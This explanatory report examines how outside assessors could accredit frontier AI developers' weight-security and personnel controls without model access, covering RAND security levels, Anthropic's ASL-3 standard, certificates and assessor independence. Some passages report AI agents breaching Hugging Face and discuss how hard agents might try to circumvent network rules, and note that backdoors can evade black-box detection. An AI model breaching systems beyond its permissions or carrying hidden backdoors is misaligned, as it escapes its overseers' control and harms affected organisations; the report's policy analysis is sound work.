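# Accrediting AI developers' security and personnel controls without access to their models

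## What an assessor can certify without access to the model

Security accreditation of an AI developer is a formal judgement by an outsider that the company protects its models and internal systems to a stated standard. The developer claims that nobody can steal its models or tamper with them, and a hospital buying an AI service, a regulator, or an insurer pricing a policy may want someone other than the developer to check whether that is true.

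Publishing more does not settle the question because, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) points out, many of the details that matter are legitimately confidential, and interpreting them takes expertise that most buyers lack. Some insurers have reacted to the uncertainty by excluding AI-related harms altogether. In other industries, an independent party examines the confidential material and publishes a conclusion. For security, much of that material is ordinary: policies, access lists, personnel files, incident records, and what the staff know about how things work in practice. An assessor can get all of it without running a model.

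### Who approves whom

Certification is an independent body's statement that an organisation meets stated criteria. The assessor is the person or firm that gathers the evidence and judges it. A profile is a named set of criteria, with a required level for each, chosen to suit a type of organisation or threat. The scope is the set of sites, systems, people, suppliers and dates that the certificate covers. A certificate that covers the customer-facing service but not the research cluster where the models are stored is no evidence that the models there are protected from theft.

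Standards bodies use "accreditation" to mean the approval of the assessors themselves. In government security work, it means the formal approval of the assessed organisation or system, usually by an official who accepts the remaining risk. "Accrediting a developer" means accreditation in the government sense.

Certification to ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, follows a typical chain of approval. The two standards organisations that publish it do not certify companies themselves. A company that wants a certificate hires a certification body, which reads records, questions staff and decides whether to issue one. A national accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain or ANAB in the United States, accredits the certification body after checking that it is competent and impartial. Accreditation bodies also review one another. None of these steps requires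 access to a developer's models.

### What needs protecting, and from whom

The main asset is the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies them can run the model on their own machines and retrain it to stop refusing requests. The second asset is the training secrets, the methods and data pipelines that would help a rival build something similar. The third is the internal systems, meaning the code, clusters and accounts through which an attacker can reach everything else. Brundage and colleagues also count sabotage as a security failure, which includes altering a model without stealing anything.

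*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists state-sponsored groups, criminals, competitors and insiders as the likely attackers. Its definition of an insider covers anyone who misuses authorised access, willingly or under pressure, including contractors and suppliers' staff. Two of its cases show that a theft need not involve the model itself. In 2025 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing information about the hardware and software behind the company's AI data centres. That August, Google reported that attackers had stolen a chatbot supplier's login tokens and used them to take data from the supplier's customers. Because attackers differ enormously in skill, the research institute RAND grades the protection of weights from SL1 to SL5 by the strength of attacker it should withstand.

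### One control, examined five ways

NIST, the US standards agency, writes its security guides for federal bodies. Its glossary entry for *assessment method* lists three ways to gather evidence: examine, interview and test. To see how they differ, suppose a developer's policy requires a manager to review the access list for the model weights every quarter and remove anyone who no longer needs access.

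The assessor examines this control by reading the policy and the last four signed lists, then comparing the removals on them with the permissions now set in the storage system. O'Reilly's *Appendix D*, a reprint of an older NIST text, also includes mechanisms and activities among the things an assessor examines, so sitting beside the manager during a review would count as examining. The assessor interviews the manager about how she decides who stays and what she does about a name she does not recognise, and might ask an engineer who changed teams in the spring when his access ended. To test the control, someone tries to open the weight store with an account that the last review removed.

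The other two terms concern what the evidence is meant to show. Assessors using NIST's *Guide for Assessing the Security Controls in Federal Information Systems* check whether controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". Auditors commonly split this assessment into design and operation.

Design effectiveness is whether the control would achieve its aim if it worked as described. The quarterly review can let a person who leaves the project the day after a review keep access for nearly three months. If the list omits automated accounts, the review also misses whatever runs under them. An assessor can find both faults in an afternoon by reading the control's written description.

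Operating effectiveness means that the control worked throughout the period under assessment. It may have failed because nobody did the third-quarter review, because the manager approved four hundred names in two minutes, or because nobody removed the people the manager had marked for removal. An assessor can determine this only from records from across the year, or a sample of them; NIST asks for a representative sample even at its basic level of coverage. A test on the day of the visit cannot replace those records, because an account that cannot open the store in November may have been able to open it all summer.

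### No access to the model, and no testing

A ban on running or inspecting the developer's models is often confused with a ban on all testing, which would limit the assessor to reading documents and asking questions.

An assessor can test a developer's controls without access to its models. Trying to log in with a revoked account, for example, involves only the permissions system. An assessor can also send staff a fake phishing email or try to enter the data centre with somebody else's badge. A penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in, can attack the whole network around the weights if the testers agree beforehand to stop at the last barrier or to go after a decoy file. Brundage and colleagues conclude from the penetration-testing field that active attack often measures security better than a static checklist, because testers combine small weaknesses that each look harmless on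 a form. A developer that refuses all testing because its models are secret has therefore justified only part of its refusal.

An assessor can still learn a lot from reading documents and interviewing staff. For example, they can largely establish from rules and records whether a company vets its contractors, or whether two people must approve an export of the weights. But an assessor who uses only these methods should expect to learn more about how technical barriers are designed than about how strong they are.

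### What counts as model internals

Model internals are the weights, the activations (the numbers a model computes while producing an answer), the checkpoints saved during training, and any privileged means of running or probing the model. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) sorts outside access into three levels. The levels were designed for evaluators who test whether a model could, for example, help with a cyberattack.

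- **AL1, black-box.** The evaluator sends the model prompts and reads what comes back. This can include checkpoints, versions without safety training and the model's raw reasoning, along with basic information about training data and safeguards.
- **AL2, grey-box.** The evaluator can also see the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word fragment, change how it samples from them, and train it further on data of the evaluator's choosing. More detailed documents come with this level.
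- **AL3, white-box.** The evaluator gets full access to activations and gradients (the signals that steer training), and to full internal evaluation reports.

An assessor with no model access falls below the lowest level in the taxonomy by Charnock and colleagues, since even AL1 involves querying the model before release. But each level also covers information and time, and the taxonomy places what a personnel assessor most needs, the developer's internal access rules for employees, at AL3. A security assessor therefore needs no access to the model but close to the maximum access to some kinds of information. The taxonomy permits this combination, as Charnock and colleagues say that companies need not offer the same level on every dimension. "No model access" is thus a poor description of how much trust the developer is extending.

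### Why developers hold back

The reasons are theft, trade secrets and cost. Hurel and colleagues, writing for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank, cover the first two in a matrix that rates how much each type of access contributes to each security risk. "High" means the access is a primary mechanism for the attack, which would be much harder without it. "Medium" means the access helps meaningfully, and "low" means it contributes indirectly. The table shows five of their eight risk columns, with a dash for combinations they did not rate.

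| Access given to the outsider | Model theft | Rebuilding the capability | Tampering with the model | Accidental exposure | Access outlasting its term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model | medium | low | – | low | medium |
| Reading internals | high | medium | – | high | – |
| Changing internals | medium | – | high | medium | high |
| Configuration | – | – | low | medium | medium |
| Training data | – | high | medium | high | – |
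| Evaluation data and results | – | medium | low | high | – |
| Tools and environment | – | – | – | – | high |
| Computing infrastructure | medium | low | medium | medium | high |

These are indicative judgements, not measured rates, drawn from published research and incidents and from workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in how much access outsiders get, supported the project. The concern about theft has at least one precedent. In February 2023 Meta distributed its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

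Trade secrets can leak even through more limited access. Charnock and colleagues note that an evaluator who sees output probabilities may be able to work out parts of a model's architecture, and that one who reviews several companies may unintentionally carry know-how between them. The developer also needs staff to build the secure environment and supervise the visitors, and the people able to do this are usually busy. Both the risks and the extra work seem manageable to Charnock and colleagues, who suggest supervised reading rooms, accounts that expire automatically and interfaces that keep the weights on the developer's own servers.

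An assessor without access to the model can still expose sensitive information. Two of the three "high" ratings for accidental exposure are for training data and evaluation results, which people can read without using the model. The matrix has no row for security policies, access lists or personnel files, so it does not directly rate a document-based assessment. But a full description of a company's defences and their gaps would be useful to any attacker, and Charnock and colleagues list outsiders' knowledge of security architecture as a risk in itself.

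### The case against withholding

An objection to accreditation without model access is that even good paperwork leaves some claims unchecked, such as the claim that nobody has tampered with the model. Charnock and colleagues report that black-box methods have proved unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. Without white-box access, they add, a backdoor can remain very hard to detect even for an evaluator who has the entire training dataset. An assessor can use access records to establish who was able to alter the weights and whether anyone logged a change, but not to establish that the model has no backdoor.

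A second difficulty is choosing the profile. How strongly a developer should guard its weights depends on what a thief could do with them, and finding that out requires testing the model. An assessor without access can certify that a company meets a given profile, but has to rely on someone else, quite possibly the developer, to judge whether that profile is strict enough for the model.

Models have also begun to act as intruders. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* recounts how OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in the summer of 2026. An assessor could have read and tested the network rules around those agents beforehand, but would have needed access to the models to assess how hard the agents would try to get around them.

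This is a good reason to evaluate models as well, but a weaker reason to reject security assessments done without model evaluations, because white-box access to a model can't show whether a dismissed contractor's badge still opens the door. Access doesn't guarantee an answer either. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face breach had six days on site and faced so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

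### What exists in late 2026

Any company can seek a general security credential, such as ISO/IEC 27001 certification or a SOC 2 report, in which an accounting firm examines a service company's controls. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls at a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers their operation over a period. Neither scheme bases its requirements on the strength of the attacker, so a company that meets either one may be well prepared for ordinary criminals but badly prepared for a foreign intelligence service.

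OpenAI has also arranged bespoke reviews. On 16 November 2026 it announced, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would examine its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring from within, work it also linked to the White House accord on AI safety. The assessors may see checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them, which is far more model access than a security auditor would ask for. However, NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) described the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo on grounds of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat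 Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed the choice of assessors. These reviews mainly cover how models behave and whether their safeguards work, and do not certify that the weights are secure against theft.

The rest consists of proposals and new state laws that touch on security. Brundage and colleagues want audits of whole companies, graded by how much confidence they justify. They wrote that, as of December 2025, frontier AI auditing in their sense did not yet exist. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a US policy proposal, argues that there is currently no agreed set of safeguards for each level of risk. It therefore calls for official hazard levels with required safeguards at each, and for independent examiners inside the developers.

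No public scheme appears to certify frontier developers, as frontier developers, against a security level defined by the kind of attacker it should stop. Outside assessments usually run under confidential contracts, so a private scheme could exist without the public knowing, but it would be of little use to the hospital or the insurer.

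## Choosing the criteria and the scope

No ready-made standard exists for frontier developers, so the people who commission an assessment have to set its scope and either choose the criteria themselves or accept the developer's. These choices can determine the result before anyone gathers evidence, because almost any company can pass an assessment that leaves out its weak points.

### Criteria by control and by attacker

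A criterion can require a specific control, such as "every export of the model weights needs two approvals". An assessor can check this by comparing the approval records with the storage system's own log of exports. But a developer can meet the criterion and still have its weights stolen. The two approvers may approve each other's requests without checking them, or a thief may copy a backup, which the company doesn't count as an export.

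A criterion can also name an attacker, as in "the weights are safe from an organised criminal group". The insurer wants to know this, but no document can show that it is true. Even a penetration test gives only partial evidence, because a failed attempt shows that one team could not break in during the weeks it had.

A profile can combine the two, as in GovAssure, the British government's own security scheme. It names an attacker and lists the controls that should stop that attacker. The assessor checks the controls, and readers of the certificate learn what the controls are for. An assessor can confirm that a developer has every control on the list, but has to trust the profile's writers that those controls are enough to stop the attacker. The writers therefore need to show how they chose the controls for that attacker.

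### RAND's five security levels

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) worked out such a link for theft. The researchers interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from password cracking to military takeover. They sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill, and collected expert estimates, from 1 to 5, of how feasible each attack was for each class.

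The researchers then assigned each defensive measure to the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on the attack that the measure counters. Eight of the attacks scored 1 for the three weakest classes, so a company needs to defend against them if it worries about foreign states but not if it worries only about criminals. Finally, the researchers revised the lists with the experts, partly to add overlapping defences in case some failed.

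| Level | Attacker it should stop | Sample measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and better hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login; a log of access; basic security training |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Weights only on servers, never on staff laptops; logs of all sensitive actions; mandatory outside reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, and insiders such as disgruntled employees | Approval by several people for sensitive access; software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
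| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | Hardware that limits how fast data can leave; encryption of the weights even while a chip is using them; vetting of investors; four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights; supervised access for everyone; eight layers |

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. A system at SL1 to SL4 can "likely thwart" its attackers, but a system at SL5 can only plausibly claim to thwart most of its attackers. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 was not yet possible, and expected companies to need help from national security agencies to reach it. A group called the SL5 Task Force has since been prototyping a version that AI companies could adopt, according to multipliercg's *Securing AI from exfiltration*.

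SL3 is the lowest useful level for assessing trusted staff. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND counts them among the biggest risks to a system at that level.

RAND warns against turning the table into a checklist for certification. It calls its lists "neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime" and accepts that a company may reach the same goal by other means. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 and argued over details of SL3, but they disagreed fundamentally about the top two levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. An SL4 certificate would therefore rest on a contested list, however carefully the assessor checked each item. SL3 is a safer basis for certification because the disagreement is smaller and many of its measures leave records.

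Experts disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights, a number that an assessor can simply count. Some insisted that a company could not secure its weights without cutting this number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. RAND suggests that better interfaces can ease the conflict, since an engineer who can run a model but not copy it poses less danger.

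A profile should require a pass on every criterion rather than a good average. RAND points out that heavy investment against one kind of attack does not make up for a gap elsewhere, since a thief can take a less secure copy of the weights if one exists.

The scale covers only the theft of weights, not tampering or the theft of training secrets. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* proposes a separate scale for those secrets, with five "insight security levels" based on 44 attacks. They are harder to contain than weights because an employee can reveal some of them in a short conversation. A company could reach SL3 for its weights and still leak its research methods, and no one could tell this from a certificate marked only "SL3".

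### Anthropic's ASL-3 standard

Anthropic wrote its own profile, the ASL-3 Security Standard, as part of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how the company put the standard into force in May 2025, when it released its model Claude Opus 4. It did so as a precaution, before it had established whether the model needed that much protection.

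The standard's first criterion required Anthropic to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". The attackers in scope were hacktivists, criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate espionage teams, internal employees, and state programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques. State programmes that single out Anthropic were out of scope, as were roughly ten other groups with state-level resources. Anthropic excluded them because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not add much to the harm they could already do. An assessor can't check this reason without access to the model.

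The requirements below the attacker criterion cover threat modelling, security controls, audits and "third-party environments", meaning models that run on a partner's machines. Anthropic reported more than 100 new controls. An employee who needs the weights has to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's approval, and the permission expires automatically. Staff computers run only approved software.

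The company also began to limit how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. The files are so large that, under a low enough limit, stealing them would take long enough for someone to notice. Anthropic called this control preliminary and said it expected to reach sufficiently low limits over time. An assessor in May 2025 could therefore have confirmed that the control existed, but not that it already achieved its purpose.

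Some criteria reveal little about security. Anthropic expected to need 5 to 10 per cent of its employees in security and related work, and reported 5.2 per cent. An assessor could verify that figure from a staff list in an hour but would learn little about whether those employees can prevent theft.

The audit requirement is closer to what an outside assessor does, but it only obliged Anthropic to "develop plans" to audit the design and implementation of its security and to share the findings with management. Anthropic expected the plans to include independent validation of the threat modelling, a sample-based audit of operating effectiveness, and periodic attacks by well-known expert testers. A developer could meet the literal requirement with a good plan and no finished audit, and it did not have to show the findings to anyone outside.

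By May 2025, outside auditors had reviewed the initial design of Anthropic's ASL-3 controls and suggested important improvements. Anthropic also cited its penetration tests and the audits behind its general certificates. It published no results from a sample-based audit of the ASL-3 controls, many of which were probably too new to have a record worth sampling.

### What the 2026 rewrite changed

Until Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026, the company was committed to keeping the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other developers did. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, explains why Anthropic dropped this commitment. The company argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful would set the pace and the world could end up less safe. The policy therefore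 separates what Anthropic plans to do by itself from what it recommends for the whole industry.

The two columns differ most on security. For models that could replace the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic recommends industry-wide security "roughly in line with RAND SL4". Its own plan is protection at least as strong as ASL-3. For models that could automate AI research, it again recommends roughly SL4, along with controls that would restrain even a company's chief executive. Its own plan is to research defences against the best-resourced attackers and to keep central logs of all critical development work, which AI systems would search for signs of insider threats and other problems.

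Anthropic has therefore made no promise of SL4 that an assessor could hold it to. The company also publishes security goals in a separate roadmap, which it calls "not hard commitments". Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, concluded that nothing in the February version was a commitment. That is slightly too strong for the July text, in which the company says it will maintain or improve on its ASL-3 protections and keep its measures equally or more robust over time. But the specific measures may change, so it is hard to check that they remain "at least as strong as ASL-3" without a dated list of the ASL-3 controls.

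Changes to goals are less of a problem if the old wording survives. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* archives goals that the company has completed or "meaningfully modified", with their original text and target dates. A sensible profile would quote the wording in force on a stated date, so that a later edit can't turn a failure into a pass.

A company can be cautious without a binding rule. The Associated Press's *Anthropic Delays the Training of Its Latest AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (2026) reported in December that Anthropic was putting off training by at least six weeks. The delay may be good judgement, but an assessor can only compare conduct with criteria written beforehand.

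### The European code and NIST's drafts

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, also pairs attackers with a list of controls. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories that develop the most capable models start by writing a "security goal" that names the attackers they intend to stop. The goal must include insiders, non-state outside attackers, and any other attackers the developer expects.

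The code's security appendix then lists measures under five headings: general security, protection of unreleased weights, hardened interfaces to those weights, insider threats, and assurance that the defences work. A signatory may replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. This flexibility suits companies with unusual systems, but it gives an assessor more to judge, because the assessor must evaluate the company's argument that the substitute is equivalent as well as check records. The code also leaves the developer much of the hardest decision, which is what attackers to defend against. Two signatories could follow the code faithfully even if only one planned for foreign intelligence services.

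NIST has been adapting its general catalogues to AI. In August 2025 it proposed a set of control overlays, each of which selects security controls from its main list and adjusts them for a particular use of AI. One of the overlays is for AI developers. In December 2025 it published a preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile, which applies its Cybersecurity Framework to AI. These documents could supply well-defined controls for a profile written by another body, but they don't specify which attacker to plan for. RAND observes that general frameworks like these have moved away from fixed levels and now tend to let each organisation set its own requirements. RAND objects that organisations can then reach very different ideas of what counts as secure, which matters more when a theft would harm people outside the company.

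### What existing certificates cover

A developer may answer a request for an assessment by sending the certificates it already has. By May 2025 Anthropic held a SOC 2 Type 2 report, ISO/IEC 27001 and ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and CSA STAR Level 2, a cloud-security certification. Under its ASL-3 standard, Anthropic treated such schemes as guidance to align with and added about 100 new controls. So it did not treat its credentials as proof that its model weights were safe from the attackers it had named.

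HITRUST, a US certification organisation that began in health care, also offers a certificate for the security of AI systems. It comes in two versions, ai1 and ai2, and a company can get either only in addition to a general HITRUST certificate.

| Scheme | What the assessor judges | Does it reach model development? |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | A service company's controls for security and, if it chooses, availability, confidentiality, processing integrity and privacy | Only if management includes the training and research systems in its description of the service |
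| ISO/IEC 27001 | How the organisation manages information security, including how it assesses risks and chooses controls | Only if the organisation puts development inside the scope |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organisation governs its AI work, including responsibilities and impact assessments | Yes, if in scope, but the subject is management more than defence against theft |
| HITRUST ai1 and ai2 | The security of AI systems already in use | No |

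The last row is an explicit rule. HITRUST certifies only implemented systems and states that it "cannot certify the AI application/system development function". A frontier developer that also sells access to its models could seek certification for that service, but not for the research cluster behind it.

HITRUST awards ai1 if a company's scores on the AI security requirements average at least 83, and ai2 if they average at least 62, provided the company also earns the underlying certificate. If a company scored 100 on nine of ten requirements and zero on the control that prevents unauthorized access to the model weights, its average would be 90, which is above the ai1 threshold. The average alone would not catch this failure, though separate rules on gaps and corrective action may.

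A company may carve out requirements that an outside supplier performs under the e1 and i1 certificates, on which ai1 depends, but not under the r2 certificate, on which ai2 depends. Two companies with the same weakness at the same cloud host could therefore get different results, because only the r2 assessor has to examine the requirements the host performs.

### Whether a cloud host's staff are insiders

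A public dispute over Anthropic's standard shows how much can depend on scope. In late 2025 a critic accused the company of breaking its own policy. The standard listed corporate espionage teams as in scope, and Claude runs in data centres belonging to Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which have strong commercial reasons to want a leading model. The critic argued that a corporate espionage team at one of these companies, with a senior executive's backing, could get physical access to the machines and extract the weights. The critic thought such a theft unlikely, but saw nothing in the policy that excluded it.

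In reply to the critic, a senior security official at Anthropic said that the ASL-3 protections applied in every environment, including cloud hosts, and that the company had made no exceptions. Another employee said that the critic's scenario was out of scope because a recent amendment had excluded "sophisticated insiders".

That amendment dates from 14 May 2025, shortly before the standard came into force. According to Anthropic's change log, the policy had until then explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The new footnote, which Anthropic reprinted in its implementation report, classifies insiders by their access to systems that process model weights. Basic insiders have no access, while sophisticated insiders have lasting access or can request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against basic insiders and put sophisticated ones out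 of scope.

The footnote doesn't make clear whether "insider" includes people employed by other companies. If the term means only Anthropic's own staff, as the phrase "internal employees" in the list of attackers suggests, then a spy at the cloud host is an outsider, and Anthropic has promised to stop him. If it means anyone with access to the machines, many of the host's technicians are sophisticated insiders, and the promise does not apply to them.

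The staff member who had cited the amendment offered a third meaning, that sophisticated insiders are people with authorised access to the weights themselves, but could not explain why the footnote referred to "systems that process" the weights. This narrower meaning would bring most of the host's technicians back into scope, because they are not authorised to access the weights.

The critic has the better case on the wording alone, because a reader who relied on the promise about corporate espionage would be unlikely to guess that it might leave out the firms that hold copies of the model. The company can fairly reply that security specialists often count suppliers' staff as insiders, as the RUSI definition in the previous section does.

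On the separate technical question, defenders of the cloud companies argued that modern platforms give their operators no way to read a customer's data, and that an outside security firm had reviewed Amazon's version and found no gaps. The critic answered that an attacker with unlimited access to the hardware could still defeat most current protections. An assessor could investigate this by examining the cloud company's machines and reading the security firm's review, but would have no reason to if the scope covered only the developer's staff.

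The standard's rule on third-party environments only required Anthropic to document how models on a partner's machines would meet the criteria. Anthropic listed the controls it required of partners, including insider-threat protections and penetration tests. To check whether partners actually had these controls, an assessor would need the partners' records, and the developer would need a contract that entitled the assessor to see them.

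The footnote also distinguishes ASL-3 from RAND's SL3, since the similar names are easy to confuse. SL3 covers insiders, and a central aim of its measures is to limit what people with authorised access can do, whereas ASL-3 excluded the insiders with the most useful access.

### A fictional developer

Northmere is an invented company used for the calculations in later sections. It has 2,000 staff, of whom 150 can reach the model weights. In the past year it made 1,200 access grants, each a temporary permission for one person, an average of eight for each of those 150 people. It keeps its weights with one outside cloud host.

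Under the ASL-3 definitions, the 150 Northmere employees who can reach the weights would be sophisticated insiders, and the other 1,850 would be basic insiders. A certificate with the ASL-3 scope would cover the risk from only the 1,850. Northmere's customers want protection from criminal groups and both kinds of insider, so Northmere's profile uses the attackers from SL3 and counts the host's staff as insiders.

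| | Criterion | Attack it addresses | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | Northmere lists every copy of the weights, including backups and copies at the host, and keeps no others | Theft of a forgotten copy | The list, compared with scans of storage systems |
| C2 | Every access grant has a written reason and a second person's prior approval, and expires within 24 hours | A stolen account, or one employee acting alone | Approval records, compared with access logs |
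| C3 | Everyone who can reach the weights passes the required checks before first access and loses access within one working day of leaving the role | An unsuitable recruit, or a former employee | Personnel records, compared with permissions |
| C4 | No employee of the cloud host can read the weights without a grant that meets C2 | An insider at the host | The host's records, system settings and staff |
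| C5 | An outside team that starts with an ordinary employee's laptop and account cannot remove a decoy file the size of the weights before security staff stop it | A criminal group that has taken over a laptop | A penetration test |

Northmere has to meet all five criteria. The first four specify controls, and C5 is a test of what an attacker can do from a defined starting position, without anyone touching the real weights. A pass on C5 would be evidence about only one attacking team and one starting position.

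The other criteria also have limits. An assessor can disprove C1 by finding an unlisted copy but cannot fully prove it. Two employees working together could satisfy C2 on paper while stealing the weights. Some of the experts RAND consulted would object that 150 people is far too many. The profile sets no maximum and relies instead on short grants and C5, a choice that a stricter customer could reasonably reject.

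The scope covers the whole year and every place where Northmere keeps or uses the weights. RAND's list of environments is a useful check against omissions: training, research on finished models, the company's internal use, the public service, and any copy that another organisation runs independently. The scope also covers contractors, who may not be counted among the 2,000 staff.

C4 will be the hardest criterion for Northmere to meet, because the evidence belongs to another company. Northmere may be tempted to remove the host from the scope and keep the other criteria. It could then meet all of those, with perfect records for all 1,200 grants, even if a technician at the host copied the weights without requesting a grant.

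## Choosing the assessor and securing independence

Northmere could leave its cloud host out of the scope only if the assessor agreed. An assessor who wants next year's contract has a reason to agree, and one who has never worked with a training cluster may not realise what the omission leaves unchecked. Northmere's customers need an assessor who can recognise the problem and is independent enough to report it.

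### What makes an assessor fit

The assessment takes two kinds of expertise. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, distinguishes technical evaluators, who understand models and attack scenarios, from assurance professionals, who have experience judging internal controls and evidence. Desai, who runs the cybersecurity assessment firm Schellman, argues that neither background qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system.

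An assessor with no access to the model needs to know less about how models behave and more about the machines that hold them. An accountant could confirm that all 1,200 of Northmere's access grants had a second approval, but not know that a debugging tool on the training cluster lets engineers read the weights without a grant. A penetration tester would probably look for such a tool, but may never have had to judge whether a year of personnel records is complete.

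Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician, says he has audited around 30 AI companies. He told Krywko, in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, that an audit team needs a counterpart for every role on the development team, because a role without one can't be audited. A security assessment needs fewer specialists. Northmere's assessor needs people who understand cluster engineering, permissions systems, staff vetting and cloud contracts, but doesn't need a specialist in training data.

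Most people who know frontier clusters well learned about them at a frontier developer, so choosing assessors for their expertise can undermine independence. A former Northmere engineer may still own Northmere shares, and a rival's former engineer may have friends there who want to learn about Northmere's practices. A mixed team is a reasonable compromise if the person who signs the result has no such ties and the others declare theirs.

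The assessor should also have had no part in designing the controls. A firm that sold Northmere its approval system would have to criticise its own product to fail Northmere. Firms that hope to sell Northmere the repairs should be ruled out too.

Friendship, like money, can bias an assessor. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies with access comparable to that of the companies' own risk teams. Chiodo objected that evaluators with a badge, a desk and an invitation to Friday drinks soon find it hard to criticise their hosts, and the legal scholar Lilian Edwards called the plan "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". An assessor who visits for a few weeks to read records faces less of this risk, but one who returns to the same people every year may also find it hard to criticise them.

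Finally, someone outside the assessor's firm should be able to check its work, because the developer's customers can't see the evidence behind a certificate.

### Who chooses and who pays

Under SOC 2, the developer picks and pays an accounting firm. Under FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, the cloud company still pays the assessor but must use one that the programme recognises, and a federal agency decides whether to accept the risk. In a third arrangement, a public body assigns the assessor or does the work itself, as government examiners do with banks.

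| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who checks the assessor | Who acts on the findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | The developer | The developer | Other accounting firms, through peer review | Each customer who reads the report |
| FedRAMP | The developer, from recognised firms | The developer | The public programme | A federal agency |
| Public assignment | A public body | Taxpayers, or all developers through a levy | The public body | The public body |

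Recognition keeps incompetent firms off the list, but a developer can still choose the most lenient firm on it. FedRAMP's better protection is the agency that makes the final decision, which loses nothing if the cloud company is unhappy with the outcome. This works only if the agency's officials read the evidence closely enough to disagree with the assessor.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes using assessors whom the developer does not pay. It responds to a June 2026 executive order under which US security agencies secretly assess the hacking abilities of new models. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for those assessments and decides which models meet it. Under the proposal, the Defense Department would bring in federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. The government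 sponsors these centres, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, and largely bars them from taking other work. Agencies would still make the final decision, as in FedRAMP.

The centres already have secure facilities and technical staff, which would suit them to checking a developer's defences against foreign spies. But the proposal covers the assessment of models, so it would have to be widened to include the security of the companies that build them. The centres would also depend on the Defense Department for their income, so they might find it hard to fail a developer that the department was relying on for an urgent project. The Federation accepts that an extra assessor would add time and cost, but considers this manageable because the centres already work under defence contracts.

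### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page Accord on Super Intelligence. The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence* quotes its four commitments. Each company will run controls on its models, assign an internal team to check them, bring in an "independent external auditor or evaluator", and send the reports to an independent committee of its board. The external auditor or evaluator is to assess whether "the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended".

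None of the four commitments mentions the theft of weights or the vetting of staff, so a company could keep all of them without asking anyone whether its weights are safe. The controls they cover monitor what models can do in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and prevent the models from hacking into other systems.

The accord also doesn't specify how often assessments should happen or what the assessor may see. Desai's main criticism is that it doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour. Her firm sells accredited assessments and would gain from the stricter rules she wants. But the text supports her criticism, since its only condition on the assessor is that they be "independent".

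The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* counts it as an advantage that each developer can choose a specialist evaluator without waiting for a government licence, and that rules can change as quickly as the technology. It adds that the Federal Trade Commission might punish a company that breaks a public promise. That threat is weak because the promise is so loose that a company can arguably keep it by hiring almost any outside evaluator.

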